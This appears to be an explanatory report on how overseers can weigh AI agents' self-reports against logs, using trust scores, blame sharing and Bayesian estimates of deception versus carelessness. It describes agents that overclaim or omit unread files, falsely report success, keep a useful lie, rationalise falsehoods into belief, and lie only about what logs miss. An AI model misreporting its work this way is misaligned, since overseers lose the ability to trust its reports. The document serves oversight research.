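| Complete runs that claim completeness (assumed) | Wrong-gap rate 2% | Wrong-gap rate 20% | Wrong-gap rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 19% |
| 95% | 1.7% | 15% | 30% |
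| 100% | 1.8% | 15% | 31% |

Every entry is below one third, so an overseer who doesn't know either rate well can still conclude that the review was probably incomplete. The exact figure deserves much less confidence, because the largest entry is more than thirty times the smallest.

For the short job, the answer depends on the guessed wrong-gap rate, so an overseer who has never tested the log can't say which account is more likely. Picking a rate in the middle would produce a precise number that no evidence supports. Until someone calibrates the log, it is more accurate to call the report and the log tied.

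## What repeated contradictions teach about whom to trust, and on what

An overseer who has used the same agent for months can judge a new report partly by how earlier ones compared with the log. If the agent's last ten claims of a complete review all conflicted with the log, the eleventh deserves less trust than the first did. The AGM postulates don't produce this result because they describe a single revision, and the best-known rules for a series of revisions don't produce it either.

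### Remembering only the content

In 1997 the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates for **iterated revision**, meaning one revision after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the second as:

If *q* implies *¬p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*

In words, if a later input contradicts an earlier one, the result is as if the earlier one had never come.

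Suppose the agent reports "I read all twelve files and the two defects are real" (*a* ∧ *d*), and the overseer accepts it. The overseer then checks the log and accepts *¬a*. Because *¬a* contradicts the report as a whole, the overseer ends up with the beliefs they would have had from the log alone. They lose both *d* and any sign that the agent was wrong. After ten such reviews, the overseer has ten correct beliefs about coverage and no belief about the agent. When the eleventh report arrives, the Success postulate requires them to accept it just as they accepted the first.

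*Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) discusses the loss of *d*. In an example taken from earlier work, someone learns that the adder and the multiplier in a circuit both work, and then that the adder doesn't. Under the postulate, they must also give up the belief that the multiplier works. To solve this, Delgrande and Jin distinguish revising by the single sentence *a* ∧ *d* from revising by the set {*a*, *d*}. Both revisions produce the same immediate beliefs, but someone who revises by the set and then learns *¬a* keeps *d*.

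They also defend the postulate. If you test the adder and find it broken, whoever told you that both parts worked may be a poor source, and you might sensibly drop everything they told you. It is also reasonable to drop only the claim about the adder. The choice depends on the source, and neither *a* ∧ *d* nor {*a*, *d*} contains any information about the source.

Robert Stalnaker found a stranger consequence of the postulate in the full version of his example about two coins in boxes. Alice and Bert report that coins 1 and 2 both show heads. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, report that both show tails. Elmer, the most reliable, reports that coin 1 shows heads. He said nothing about coin 2, so we should still believe Dora that it shows tails. But his report contradicts Carla and Dora's joint report, so under the postulate we discard both halves of it and go back to believing Bert that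 coin 2 shows heads. An overseer could make the same mistake with a corrected log. Suppose an agent reports that the tests and the build both passed, a log shows that both failed, and a corrected log shows that the tests passed. Under the postulate, the overseer would again believe that the build passed.

Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, analyse the coin example with a probability model that represents both the coins and the five reports. If the reports are independent, Elmer's report has no effect on what to believe about coin 2. If the coins or the reports are correlated, it may. The modeler has to specify which is the case, and a list of accepted sentences doesn't contain that information. The paper considers only believers who never lose trust in whatever produces their evidence, so it leaves out the case that matters most here.

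The remedy is to record who said what in each review, as the overseer does by accepting *r* and *l* instead of *a* and *¬a*. These entries don't contradict each other, so later ones never erase earlier ones, and the overseer can count how often the agent's claims conflict with the log.

### A running score for each agent

Hunter, in *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* (2024), turns such a count into a score. A **trust state** *T* gives each agent a whole number, its rank. A lower rank means more trust, and the overseer trusts any agent whose rank is 0 or below. Each time an observation agrees with one of the agent's reports, its rank falls by *s*. Each time an observation conflicts with a report, its rank rises by *w*. After *n* agreements and *m* conflicts, the rank of agent *A* is:

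*T*<sub>new</sub>(*A*) = *T*(*A*) − *ns* + *mw*

Hunter derives this rule from seven postulates. Two of them require agreements to increase trust and conflicts to reduce it. A third requires that changing trust in one agent not affect trust in the others. The remaining four make the size of each change the same for every agent and every starting rank. Hunter proves that the only operations satisfying all seven are those that use two fixed positive whole numbers, *s* and *w*.

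For example, assume that *s* is 1, *w* is 5 and an unfamiliar agent starts at rank 3.

| Record so far | Rank | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 3 | No |
| 3 agreements | 0 | Yes |
| 7 agreements | −4 | Yes |
| 7 agreements, 1 conflict | 1 | No |
| 8 agreements, 1 conflict | 0 | Yes |

The postulates don't fix the values of *s* and *w*. If *w* were 1, the record in the bottom row would give a rank of −4, and if *w* were 10, it would give 5. Hunter proves that for any record with at least one agreement and one conflict, some choice of the two numbers increases trust, another reduces it, and a third leaves it unchanged. A single conflict could count as much as a million agreements. An overseer can therefore use the theory to tally agreements and conflicts, but not to decide how serious a contradiction is.

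Hunter also applies new ranks to old reports. In his example, Alma, an untrusted witness, tells an investigator that someone forced a door open and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan, a trusted witness, denies both. The investigator then finds a crowbar. With *s* and *w* both equal to 2, Alma's rank goes from 1 to −1 and Juan's from −1 to 1. The investigator now trusts Alma, so they return to her report and also believe that the door was forced.

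Revisiting earlier reports in this way can be useful, because an overseer may have dismissed an early report from an agent that later proved accurate. But if each agent has only one rank, accuracy on one subject leads the overseer to believe the agent more on every other, even though being right about a crowbar is not much evidence that the agent is right about a door.

In a second version of the story, Juan starts at −3 and stays trusted despite his mistake. Hunter concludes that the investigator would not believe the door was forced, because Juan denied it after Alma had claimed it. This is correct for the default method in Hunter's software, which changes as few basic facts as possible. But Hunter's definition requires an operation that satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, and any such operation gives the opposite answer (derived here). The crowbar contradicts Juan's report as a whole,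 so under the second postulate the investigator's beliefs end up as if Juan had never made the report, and Alma's claim about the door stands.

### How much a contradiction should count

Likelihood ratios offer a way to choose *s* and *w*. Assume that there are two kinds of agent. A reliable one makes accurate reports with probability *x*, and an unreliable one does so with a lower probability *y*. An accurate report multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by *x*/*y*. An inaccurate one multiplies them by (1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*). Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into the additions and subtractions of Hunter's score, and the ratio of the two weights becomes:

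*w*/*s* = ln[(1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*)] / ln(*x*/*y*)

If *x* is 95% and *y* is 60%, an accurate report multiplies the odds by about 1.58 and an inaccurate one divides them by 8. The weights are ln 8 ≈ 2.08 for a conflict and ln 1.58 ≈ 0.46 for an agreement, so a conflict counts about 4.5 times as much. Rounding to *s* = 1 and *w* = 5 is reasonable.

The ratio also sets a pass mark, the accuracy *w*/(*s* + *w*) at which an agent's rank stays level on average. More accurate agents tend to move towards trust and less accurate ones away from it. The accuracies in the table are assumed, and the other columns are calculated for this report.

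| Reliable agent's accuracy | Unreliable agent's accuracy | *w*/*s* | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 95% | 60% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 99% | 60% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 95% | 90% | 12.8 | 93% |

In the bottom row, both kinds of agent make mostly accurate reports, so another accurate report reveals very little about which kind made it, while an inaccurate one is twice as likely to come from the unreliable kind.

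Hunter's software weights agreements and conflicts equally by default. By the formula, equal weights are right only if *y* = 1 − *x*, meaning that the unreliable agent is wrong as often as the reliable one is right. An agent that always claims to have finished doesn't meet this condition, because its claim is true whenever it did finish, so equal weights are too lenient towards it.

If new agents start at rank 0 with even odds of being reliable, then rank 0 in the formula also means a 50% chance of reliability. Using the 95% and 60% figures, an overseer who wants 95% confidence before trusting an agent would need seven agreements in a row. They could build this in by starting new agents at rank 7.

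However, a score that adds up forever lets an agent store trust. With *s* = 1 and *w* = 5, an agent that is accurate in 450 of 500 checks moves down 200 ranks. If it started at 0, it could then make 40 false claims in a row and still be trusted.

The score also doesn't show how much evidence there is. Five agreements and one conflict leave the rank where it started, and so do 50 agreements and ten conflicts. *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) uses a method that keeps more information. Its simulated agents gossip about one another's honesty, and each stores its opinion of another as a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible rates of honesty. The curve is set by two numbers, which can represent how many honest and dishonest statements have been counted so far. An overseer could count accurate and inaccurate reports instead. If all rates start out equally likely,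 the average estimate after *n* accurate and *m* inaccurate reports is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 2). This gives 75% for the smaller record, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and 82% for the larger, with a standard deviation of 5 (both calculated here).

### Credit for saying little

Hunter's definition of agreement is flawed because an agent gains trust whenever its report is consistent with the observation. "I went through the modules with care" is consistent with almost any log, so an agent that writes it gains as much trust as one that correctly lists the files it skipped. With *s* = 1 and *w* = 5, five such reports make up for one false claim.

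An overseer using this rule would reward every omission in OverclaimBench, and omissions made up 18.7% of runs.

Hunter's software uses a stricter test. It raises trust in an agent only if the observation implies the agent's report, and lowers trust only if the observation implies that the report is false. (The software also reverses the scale, so higher numbers mean more trust.) Under this test, the vague sentence about the modules no longer raises trust. But an agent can still gain trust by making true claims too weak to be wrong. For example, a log of the commands would confirm GPT-5.6-terra's statement that it had compiled all 221 modules, although it had left many of them unopened.

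Likelihood ratios handle this better because they depend on how hard the claim was to get right. If a reliable and an unreliable agent would both be accurate on a claim 99% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the claim should earn no credit. An overseer who uses fixed values of *s* and *w* should therefore score only specific claims that an unreliable agent would often get wrong, such as "I read every file". Asking every agent the same question about coverage would also help, because an agent then couldn't improve its score by choosing what to mention.

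### Losing trust on one subject

A trust partition can show that an agent is good at finding defects but bad at describing its coverage, which a single rank can't. Booth and Hunter assume the overseer knows this partition in advance. *Who's the Expert?* shows how to learn one from a history of reports.

The input is a list of entries, each with a source, a case and a claim. One source is completely reliable. The others have expertise on some subjects and not on others, and nobody knows at the start which. A source has expertise on *p* if, in every possible situation, it can tell whether *p* is true. The framework assumes that sources are honest, that an expert is never wrong, and that expertise is the same in every case. So if a source claims *p* and the completely reliable source shows that *p* is false, the first source has no expertise on *p*, and this applies to all its other claims about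 *p*, earlier and later.

In the paper's example, Dr. A claims that patient 2 has condition X, and Dr. B disagrees. We then learn that Dr. A had said patient 1 did not have X, although a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 does. Dr. A is therefore not an expert on X, which gives us a reason to believe Dr. B about patient 2, even though nobody has tested that patient.

An overseer can apply this method to agents by treating each review as a case and the log as the completely reliable source. If the log of one review contradicts the agent's claim to have read everything, the overseer stops trusting the agent's coverage claims in all reviews, including those whose logs are lost. The method's main attraction is that the overseer can learn from reviews with logs how to read the reports from reviews without them.

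A contradiction on coverage doesn't remove expertise on defects. Whether the overseer goes on to believe the agent about defects depends on how generous they are. Suppose the agent reported *a* ∧ *d* and the log shows *¬a*. The paper compares several rules:

- The most cautious rule draws only the conclusions that the history forces, and leaves *d* open.
- A second rule credits each source with expertise on as many basic sentences as the history allows. It leads the overseer to believe *d*.
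- A third credits each source with the ability to draw as many distinctions between situations as possible. It leaves *d* open again, because an agent can draw just as many distinctions without being an expert on *d*.

In this framework, the overseer's knowledge only grows, so no number of accurate reports can restore an agent's expertise on a subject it was wrong about. An agent that is wrong once in a thousand reviews ends up in the same position on that subject as one that is wrong every time. This corresponds to an infinite *w* in Hunter's score.

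Such severity is risky when the log isn't perfect. Suppose an agent completes every review and reports each one accurately, but the log wrongly shows a gap in 2% of complete reviews, the lower of the two error rates assumed earlier. Over 50 reviews, the agent has a 64% chance of permanently losing its standing because of at least one wrong gap. At the 20% rate, the chance is already 89% after ten reviews (both figures calculated here).

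In Booth and Hunter's model, a source with expertise on *a* also has expertise on *¬a*, so once an agent has falsely claimed a complete review, an overseer using this method can no longer learn anything from its saying "I did not read all the files". But an agent that admits a gap is usually worth believing, so the overseer should keep separate records for claims of complete work and admissions of gaps.

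### Sharing the blame between agents

When several agents contribute to a false report, the overseer also has to decide whose record it should count against. In *Consistency-Based Reliability Assessment*, Cholvy, Perrussel and colleagues (2015) assess sources known only through their reports. They measure how inconsistent the reports are with one another and with some trusted knowledge, then divide that inconsistency among the sources.

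They divide it by the **Shapley value**, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. Imagine that the agents hand in their reports one at a time. Each agent's contribution is the inconsistency that its report adds to those already handed in. This depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For *n* agents and an inconsistency measure *I*, the blame for agent *i* is:

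Blame(*i*) = Σ<sub>*C*</sub> [(|*C*| − 1)! (*n* − |*C*|)! / *n*!] × [*I*(*C*) − *I*(*C* without *i*)]

The sum covers every group *C* that includes *i*, and |*C*| is the number of agents in the group. In the simplest version, *I*(*C*) is 1 if the group's reports contradict one another or the trusted knowledge, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a subagent falsely claims to have read file 12, and the main agent repeats this in its final report. The overseer trusts the logs, which show that nobody read the file. There are two orders:

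1. If the subagent's report comes first, it creates the contradiction, and the main agent's report adds nothing.
2. If the main agent's report comes first, it creates the contradiction, and the subagent's report adds nothing.

Each agent is responsible in one of the two orders, so each gets a blame of 1/2. Cholvy and colleagues also offer a measure that counts separate conflicts. It gives each agent a blame of 1, so the blame is again equal. Both results were calculated here.

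The shares are equal because the measure depends only on what the agents reported. *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2008) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. (This is Anthony Hunter, not the Aaron Hunter of the trust states.) One of the conditions, symmetry, requires that two parties that add the same amount to every group get the same share. The two agents made the same claim, so symmetry requires their shares to be equal.

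The subagent misdescribed its own work, and the main agent passed on the claim without checking it. If the subagent had told the truth, the main agent would probably have done so too, but the reverse does not hold. If the logs include the messages between the agents, an overseer can see which agent relied on the other. It then makes sense to record a false report for the subagent and a failure to verify for the main agent.

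The method has other problems. With the simplest measure, ten agents that repeat the same false claim get a blame of 1/10 each, so the agent that started it looks better the more often others repeat it. When two agents have equal blame, Cholvy and colleagues break the tie by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, which would rank "main agent" below "subagent". An agent whose reports play no part in any contradiction always ranks at the top, even if it reported nothing. Cholvy and colleagues recognize that their method punishes inconsistency without rewarding accuracy. *Using inconsistency measures for estimating reliability* (Cholvy, Perrussel and Thévenin, 2017) adds a way to combine rankings based on different measures, which could reduce dependence on any one measure.

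The result changes if the overseer counts the log as one more source instead of trusting it. With three parties, the log and two agents, a contradiction appears once the log and at least one agent have reported. The log completes the contradiction unless it reports first, which means in two thirds of the possible orders. Its share of the blame is therefore 2/3, and each agent's is 1/6. If *n* agents repeat a claim that the log contradicts, the log's share is *n*/(*n* + 1) (calculated here). The method amounts to a majority vote, which a main agent will win if enough of its subagents repeat its claim.

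### Blame that builds up over many reviews

Hunter and Konieczny apply the same idea to sentences instead of agents. They find each minimal inconsistent set, which is an inconsistent set of sentences that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The members of each set share one unit of blame equally, and a sentence's total blame is the sum of its shares. In the twelve-file case, *r*, *r → a*, *l* and *l → ¬a* form one minimal inconsistent set, so each gets 1/4, which doesn't help in choosing between them.

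Suppose the same kind of conflict occurs in ten reviews. Each review has its own report and log, but the same two linking assumptions apply to all of them: "if this agent reports a complete review, the review was complete" and "if this log shows a gap, the review was incomplete". This gives ten minimal inconsistent sets, one for each review. Each report and each log reading belongs to only one set, so it still scores 1/4. The two general assumptions belong to all ten, so each scores 2.5 (calculated here). Their higher scores fit the fact that one bad assumption is a more natural explanation than ten separate misreadings.

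The two assumptions are still tied. To separate them, the overseer needs cases that involve one without the other. If a second agent's claims also conflict with the same log in ten reviews, the assumption about the log is involved in 20 conflicts and its total rises to 5, while the total for each agent stays at 2.5. The overseer would then suspect the log more than either agent. That would be sensible if the agents were unrelated, but copies of one model may both be making the same mistake.

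### Copies are not independent witnesses

Two instances of one model have the same weights and often similar instructions. Overseers can go wrong about them in two opposite ways.

One mistake is to keep a separate trust record for each copy of a model. Hunter's third postulate requires that a change of trust in one agent leave trust in the others unchanged, which is reasonable for two people such as Alma and Juan. But if one copy of a model claims to have read files that it skipped, the other copies will probably do the same in the same circumstances. An overseer who opens a new record for every instance would also learn little, because most instances do one job and then disappear.

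The other mistake is to count agreement among copies of one model as corroboration. In OverclaimBench, agents that opened every file still missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Suppose five such agents report that a particular kind of defect is absent, and that they never report a defect that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five would miss a real defect is 0.324<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.4%, and their agreement favors there being no defect by a likelihood ratio of 280. If all five always miss the same defects, the chance is still 32.4% and the ratio is only 3.1, the same as for a single agent (calculated here). Copies of one model probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and an overseer can find out where by planting defects and counting how often the copies miss the same ones.

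Hunter's software makes the second mistake easy. It has an optional rule that increases trust in an agent whose report follows from a much more trusted agent's report. A copy, or a main agent that repeats what a trusted subagent told it, would gain trust without giving the overseer any new information.

An overseer should keep one track record for all copies of a model and count their agreement as little more than one report. Each track record should cover the model in a particular role, since behavior also depends on the task. The Claude models in OverclaimBench's delegation experiment disclosed gaps far less often when they had subagents, so a track record from solo work would have been a poor guide to their reports when they managed subagents.

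### What a new version inherits

When a company replaces a model, the overseer's long record describes an agent that no longer exists. *Who's the Expert?* assumes that expertise never changes, so a new version under the old name would be distrusted on every subject where the old one had lost trust. The paper acknowledges that letting expertise change would be natural if the cases were different points in time. Liberatore (2016), in *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment*, also assumes that a source is equally reliable throughout, and suggests treating a source that varies as two sources. An overseer who did this with a new version would start with no record of its reliability.

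An overseer wastes information by ignoring an earlier model's record when judging its successor, or by assuming that the record carries over unchanged. Successive models from one company have much in common, but false reports can become rarer or more frequent. On Anthropic's shared training tasks, the rate of flagged reports fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

A compromise is to carry over part of the old version's record. Suppose the old version made 95 accurate reports and five inaccurate ones, and six of the new version's first ten reports are accurate. The table applies the Beta estimate from above to these assumed counts.

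| Share of the old record carried over | Estimated accuracy of the new version |
|---|---|
| All | 91% |
| One fifth | 81% |
| None | 58% |

If the overseer counts the full record of earlier versions, four errors in the new version's ten reports hardly change the estimate of its reliability, but ignoring that record leaves only ten reports to base the estimate on. How much of the record to count depends on how much the versions differ, which the overseer can estimate from how much earlier updates changed the results.

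A new model version can also make the log seem more or less reliable. In OverclaimBench, Claude Sonnet 5 often used subagents and Claude Opus 5 never did. If an overseer with only the main log switched from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5, conflicts between the reports and the log would become more common even if the reports were just as accurate. The overseer would be wrong to count all of those conflicts against the new model. A scaffold update can have the same effect if it changes what the log records.

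### Which reports the overseer checks

All these methods learn from the reports that the overseer compares with a log, which are seldom a random sample because people check what looks suspicious or is easy to check. Suppose an agent has claimed 1,000 times that its review was complete, 100 of those claims are false, and the overseer checks 100 of the 1,000. The number of false claims found in each case is assumed, and the scoring again uses *s* = 1 and *w* = 5.

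| Claims checked | False claims found | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| A random 100 | 10 | −40 |
| The 100 most suspicious | 40 | +140 |
| The 100 easiest to check | 2 | −88 |

The agent is the same in every row, but an overseer who checks only suspicious claims comes to distrust it, while one who checks only easy claims comes to trust it far more than its record justifies. Published evidence has the same weakness, because neither developers' complaints nor OverclaimBench's tasks are a random sample of agents' work.

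The overseer can keep checking suspicious claims and correct for the bias this introduces by also checking a random sample of the rest and weighting the results. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 claims look suspicious, and the overseer checks all of them plus a random 90 of the other 900. They find 40 false claims in the first group and, on average, six in the second. Each claim checked in the second group represents ten, so the estimate is 40 + 60 = 100 false claims in 1,000, or 10%, which is correct. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 46 in 190, or 24%.

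The correction works only if every claim had some chance of being checked. If the logs of an agent's longest jobs are incomplete or deleted, the overseer's record consists of short jobs, on which agents probably skip fewer files. No weighting of that record can account for the false reports on long jobs.

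## Whether a contradiction is evidence of dishonesty

A track record of contradictions shows how often an agent's reports are false, but not why. The reason affects what else the overseer should believe, because an agent that lied about its coverage might also invent or hide a defect.

### Honesty and accuracy

Whether a report is true does not establish whether the agent that made it is honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore measure honesty and accuracy separately. To find out what a model believes, they ask it a neutral question several times, and they record no belief if the answers are inconsistent. They then ask the same question in a setting that encourages a false answer, such as a press statement. They count the model as lying if its statement differs from its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief is false.

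In tests of models from 2025 and earlier, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. Similarly, if an agent's reports match its logs better than its predecessor's did, the agent may be more capable without being more honest.

The table applies the distinction to the twelve files.

| Reads the agent believed it made | Reads it reported | Actual reads | Accurate report? | Honest report? |
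|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Twelve | Nine | No | No |
| Twelve | Twelve | Nine | No | Yes |
| Nine | Twelve | Twelve | Yes | No |
| Nine | Nine | Twelve | No | Yes |

An overseer with only the report and the log can't tell the top two rows apart, because the report and the log are the same in both. An agent could fall into the third row if a subagent read the last three files without the agent's knowledge. A complete log would then match the agent's report, even though the agent was lying.

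Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose testing software for "honesty bugs". Let *F* be 1 if the situation calls for faithful reporting and 0 if it doesn't. For a sentence *p*, let *J*(*p*) be 1 if the model judges *p* true when it makes its final claim and 0 if it judges *p* false. Let *R*(*p*) be 1 if the report affirms *p* and 0 if the report denies it. The agent has an honesty bug if:

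*F* = 1 and *J*(*p*) ≠ *R*(*p*) for at least one *p*

An agent is not being dishonest when it bluffs in a game that allows bluffing, or when it cites a nonexistent paper that it believes is real.

Suppose the log shows that a test failed, but the agent reports that all tests passed. Xiao and colleagues count this as an honesty bug if the agent wrote in its reasoning, just before the report, that one test had failed. Otherwise, they call the report factually incorrect and the verdict on honesty "inconclusive". They accept only the original reasoning text as direct evidence, but commercial services may provide only a summary of it, or nothing. For many agents, the verdict would therefore be inconclusive in nearly every conflict between report and log, unless the overseer had another kind of evidence.

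### A false report that was probably a mistake

A browser agent running on Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website. After it submitted a username and password, the page showed a Logout link, and the agent correctly noted that the login had worked. It then clicked that link, which logged it out. In its final report, the agent said that a Login link was present, "indicating a successful login".

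The log contradicts the report, since the agent's last recorded action ended the session. But the agent probably misunderstood the page. An agent that wanted to deceive would be unlikely to cite a Login link, which is evidence that nobody is logged in. The failure also disappeared when extra links moved the Logout link further down the page, although the new layout gave the agent no less reason to lie.

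### A calculation with three kinds of agent

To estimate how much a contradiction should raise an overseer's suspicion, suppose there are three kinds of agent. A deceptive agent says things it believes are false when that helps it. A careless agent reports what it believes but often loses track of its work. An accurate agent rarely gets its reports wrong. The priors and the chances of a contradiction are assumptions, and the results are our own calculations.

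| Kind of agent | Prior | Chance of a contradiction | Probability after a contradiction | Probability after a run without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 10% | 30% | 19% | 8% |
| Careless | 30% | 40% | 74% | 21% |
| Accurate | 60% | 2% | 7% | 70% |

To get the 19%, the overseer multiplies each prior by the chance of a contradiction under that explanation, which gives 0.030, 0.120 and 0.012. These add up to 0.162, and 0.030 is 19% of that.

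The contradiction is evidence of dishonesty, because it nearly doubles the probability that the agent is deceptive. But the agent is still four times as likely to be careless as deceptive. A run without a contradiction lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to 8%, because the deceptive agent produces no contradiction in 70% of its runs.

More contradictions wouldn't establish whether the agent is deceptive or careless. With these numbers, each one is slightly more likely to come from a careless agent than a deceptive one. If the runs are independent, the probability of deception after three contradictions in a row is 12%, and the probability of carelessness is 88%.

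A careful deceiver is harder to find because an agent that knows the overseer reads the log might lie only about things the log doesn't record. If a deceptive agent contradicts the log in 5% of runs, a contradiction lowers the probability of deception from 10% to 4%. Ten runs in a row without a contradiction almost rule out a careless agent but leave the probability of deception at 11%.

### Reasoning text that states the truth

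An overseer who can read the agent's reasoning has better evidence. Suppose the truth appears in the reasoning just before the false report in 50% of a deceptive agent's contradictions, and in 5% of the contradictions from each of the other two kinds of agent. Finding the truth there raises the probability of deception from 19% to 69%, while looking and not finding it lowers the probability from 19% to 11%.

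The 5% figure for careless agents allows for the ways an agent might honestly contradict its own reasoning. For example, it might note a failed test, then lose the note when the scaffold shortens its context. The reasoning text might also misrepresent the model's judgment. If the figure were 20%, the probability of deception would reach only 38%.

The assumed 50% is close to a rate observed in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026). The paper simulated a company in which personal agents divided up work for four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, privately refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because of past harassment, but one of them had to. The agents had instructions to keep private matters private, while another agent kept pressing them for reasons. An agent could give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give in.

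Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the pairing with Bob, and 41 of those made false claims. Twenty of the 41 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. The other 21 did not, though they had read the contradicting fact earlier in the run.

In 18 of the 20 cases, the agent went on to argue away the doubt it had acknowledged, and in 12 of those it ended up treating the false claim as true. Xiao and colleagues define an honesty bug by comparing a claim with the model's final judgment, so an agent could avoid one by first convincing itself that the false claim is true. To catch this, an overseer can check what changed the agent's mind. For example, an agent has good reason to revise a judgment about coverage if it has opened another file, but not if it merely wants a different answer.

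### Errors in the agent's favor, and how it responds to a challenge

A careless agent should sometimes make mistakes that count against it, such as reporting nine reads when it made twelve. If all of a deceptive agent's errors favor it, but only half of a careless agent's do, then five favorable errors in a row support deception over carelessness by 32 to 1. If 80% of the careless agent's errors are favorable, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The 80% figure may be realistic, because some agents tend to report what they planned instead of what they did, and plans usually assume success.

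There is little published evidence on how often agents understate their work. Smyth and colleagues assign every run that touched all the files to a single category, whatever its report claimed. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out cases in which an agent finished a task but didn't claim to have finished it.

The overseer can also show the agent the log and ask again. This gives a careless agent a chance to correct itself, so repeating the claim without an explanation is more suspicious than making it once. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* lists a similar behavior, "doubling down" on an earlier falsehood, among the MASK benchmark's six kinds of test. In one of Taraz and colleagues' runs, an agent posted a claim and immediately noticed that it was false. It considered correcting the claim but kept it because it was useful, and admitted this only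 to Alice.

Police interviewers use a technique called the strategic use of evidence, in which they ask a suspect for a full account before revealing what they know. A guilty suspect is more likely than an innocent one to contradict evidence they didn't expect. An overseer could ask "Which files did you open?" before mentioning the log. The technique probably works less well on an AI agent, which often still has the tool results in its context and may have information that software records its calls.

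Even an admission can be false. In tests from *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If a deceptive agent confesses 60% of the time (an assumed rate), a confession has a likelihood ratio of 3 when innocent agents confess 20% of the time, and 24 when they confess 2.5% of the time.

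### Evidence from inside the model

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of false reports in models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They gave three small open models some tasks they could complete and others with broken tools or missing files. Using 3,210 runs, they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict which reports would falsely claim success. Given one run with a false report and one without, the probe rated the false one as riskier 91% to 93% of the time. Language-model judges that read the text of the runs did so at most 84% of the time.

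The probe doesn't show that a model knew its report was false. Xu and colleagues trained it on mismatches between reports and actions, which they say are not evidence of intent. All the false reports also came from tasks that the agent couldn't complete as asked, so the probe may have partly learned to recognize those tasks. In support of this, the probe became less accurate when the researchers removed its data from the first step, before any tool had failed.

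A probe that detects what the model takes to be true would give better evidence of a lie. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models on puzzles about whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. The training rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, and some models learned to give that answer when it was wrong. In one group of models, a probe fitted before this training could still recover the correct answer afterwards. Such a model represents one answer and gives another, which looks more like bluffing than confusion.

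Xu and colleagues also used their probe to trigger corrections. When it indicated a high risk, the software prompted the agent to check its claims against its own history. The rate of false reports fell by 40.6 percentage points on average. For Qwen3-8B, under a prompt that urged it not to give up, the rate fell from 80.9% to 19.7%. These corrections are useful whatever caused the false reports, but they don't reveal the cause. A careless agent would correct itself when asked to check, and a deceptive one might too, because it had reason to think someone was watching.

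### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Courts face a similar problem with witnesses. An old legal maxim holds that someone who testifies falsely about one matter should not be believed about anything else. The American judge Richard Posner (2007) rejected this maxim in *Kadia, Henry A. v. Mukasey, Michael*, where an immigration judge had disbelieved an asylum seeker from Cameroon, partly because the man's testimony differed from his earlier written statement.

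Posner found that the immigration judge had not separated important lies from innocent mistakes, such as a wrong date for an arrest more than four years earlier. The judge also suspected forgery because two documents contained "die heart" instead of "diehard", but "die heart" is a common variant in Cameroon. An overseer can likewise misread an agent's wording and wrongly conclude that the agent lied.

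American courts disagree about the maxim. In *Li v. Holder* (2013), another appeals court allowed immigration judges to use it when inconsistencies on one claim are material.

The three-way calculation supports partly believing an agent whose report contradicts the record. If a deceptive agent's other claims are true 50% of the time, a careless agent's 85% and an accurate agent's 98%, another claim by the agent has an 89% chance of being true before any contradiction. That chance falls to 79% after one contradiction, and to 61% if the agent also stated the truth in its reasoning just before the false report.

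Posner also criticized the questioning. The man had written that his captors poured burning rubber on his back. The immigration judge asked about that detention without asking whether anything else had happened, then held the man's silence about the rubber against him. An overseer makes the same mistake by treating an agent's failure to mention a gap as a lie when nobody asked what the agent had covered.

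### Overclaims and omissions

In OverclaimBench, an agent that said nothing about unread files left out information that the prompt had requested. The table shows what five of the twelve models did when they had not touched every file. The last two columns are calculated here from the published counts.

| Model | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Misleading in total | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
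| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% | 24.5% |

Grok-4.6 and Fable 5 admitted their gaps almost equally often, but Grok usually left the gap out, while Fable usually denied it. An overseer who counted only contradictions would therefore conclude that Grok was far more honest. Opus 5 had the eighth-fewest overclaims of the twelve models but the fewest misleading reports.

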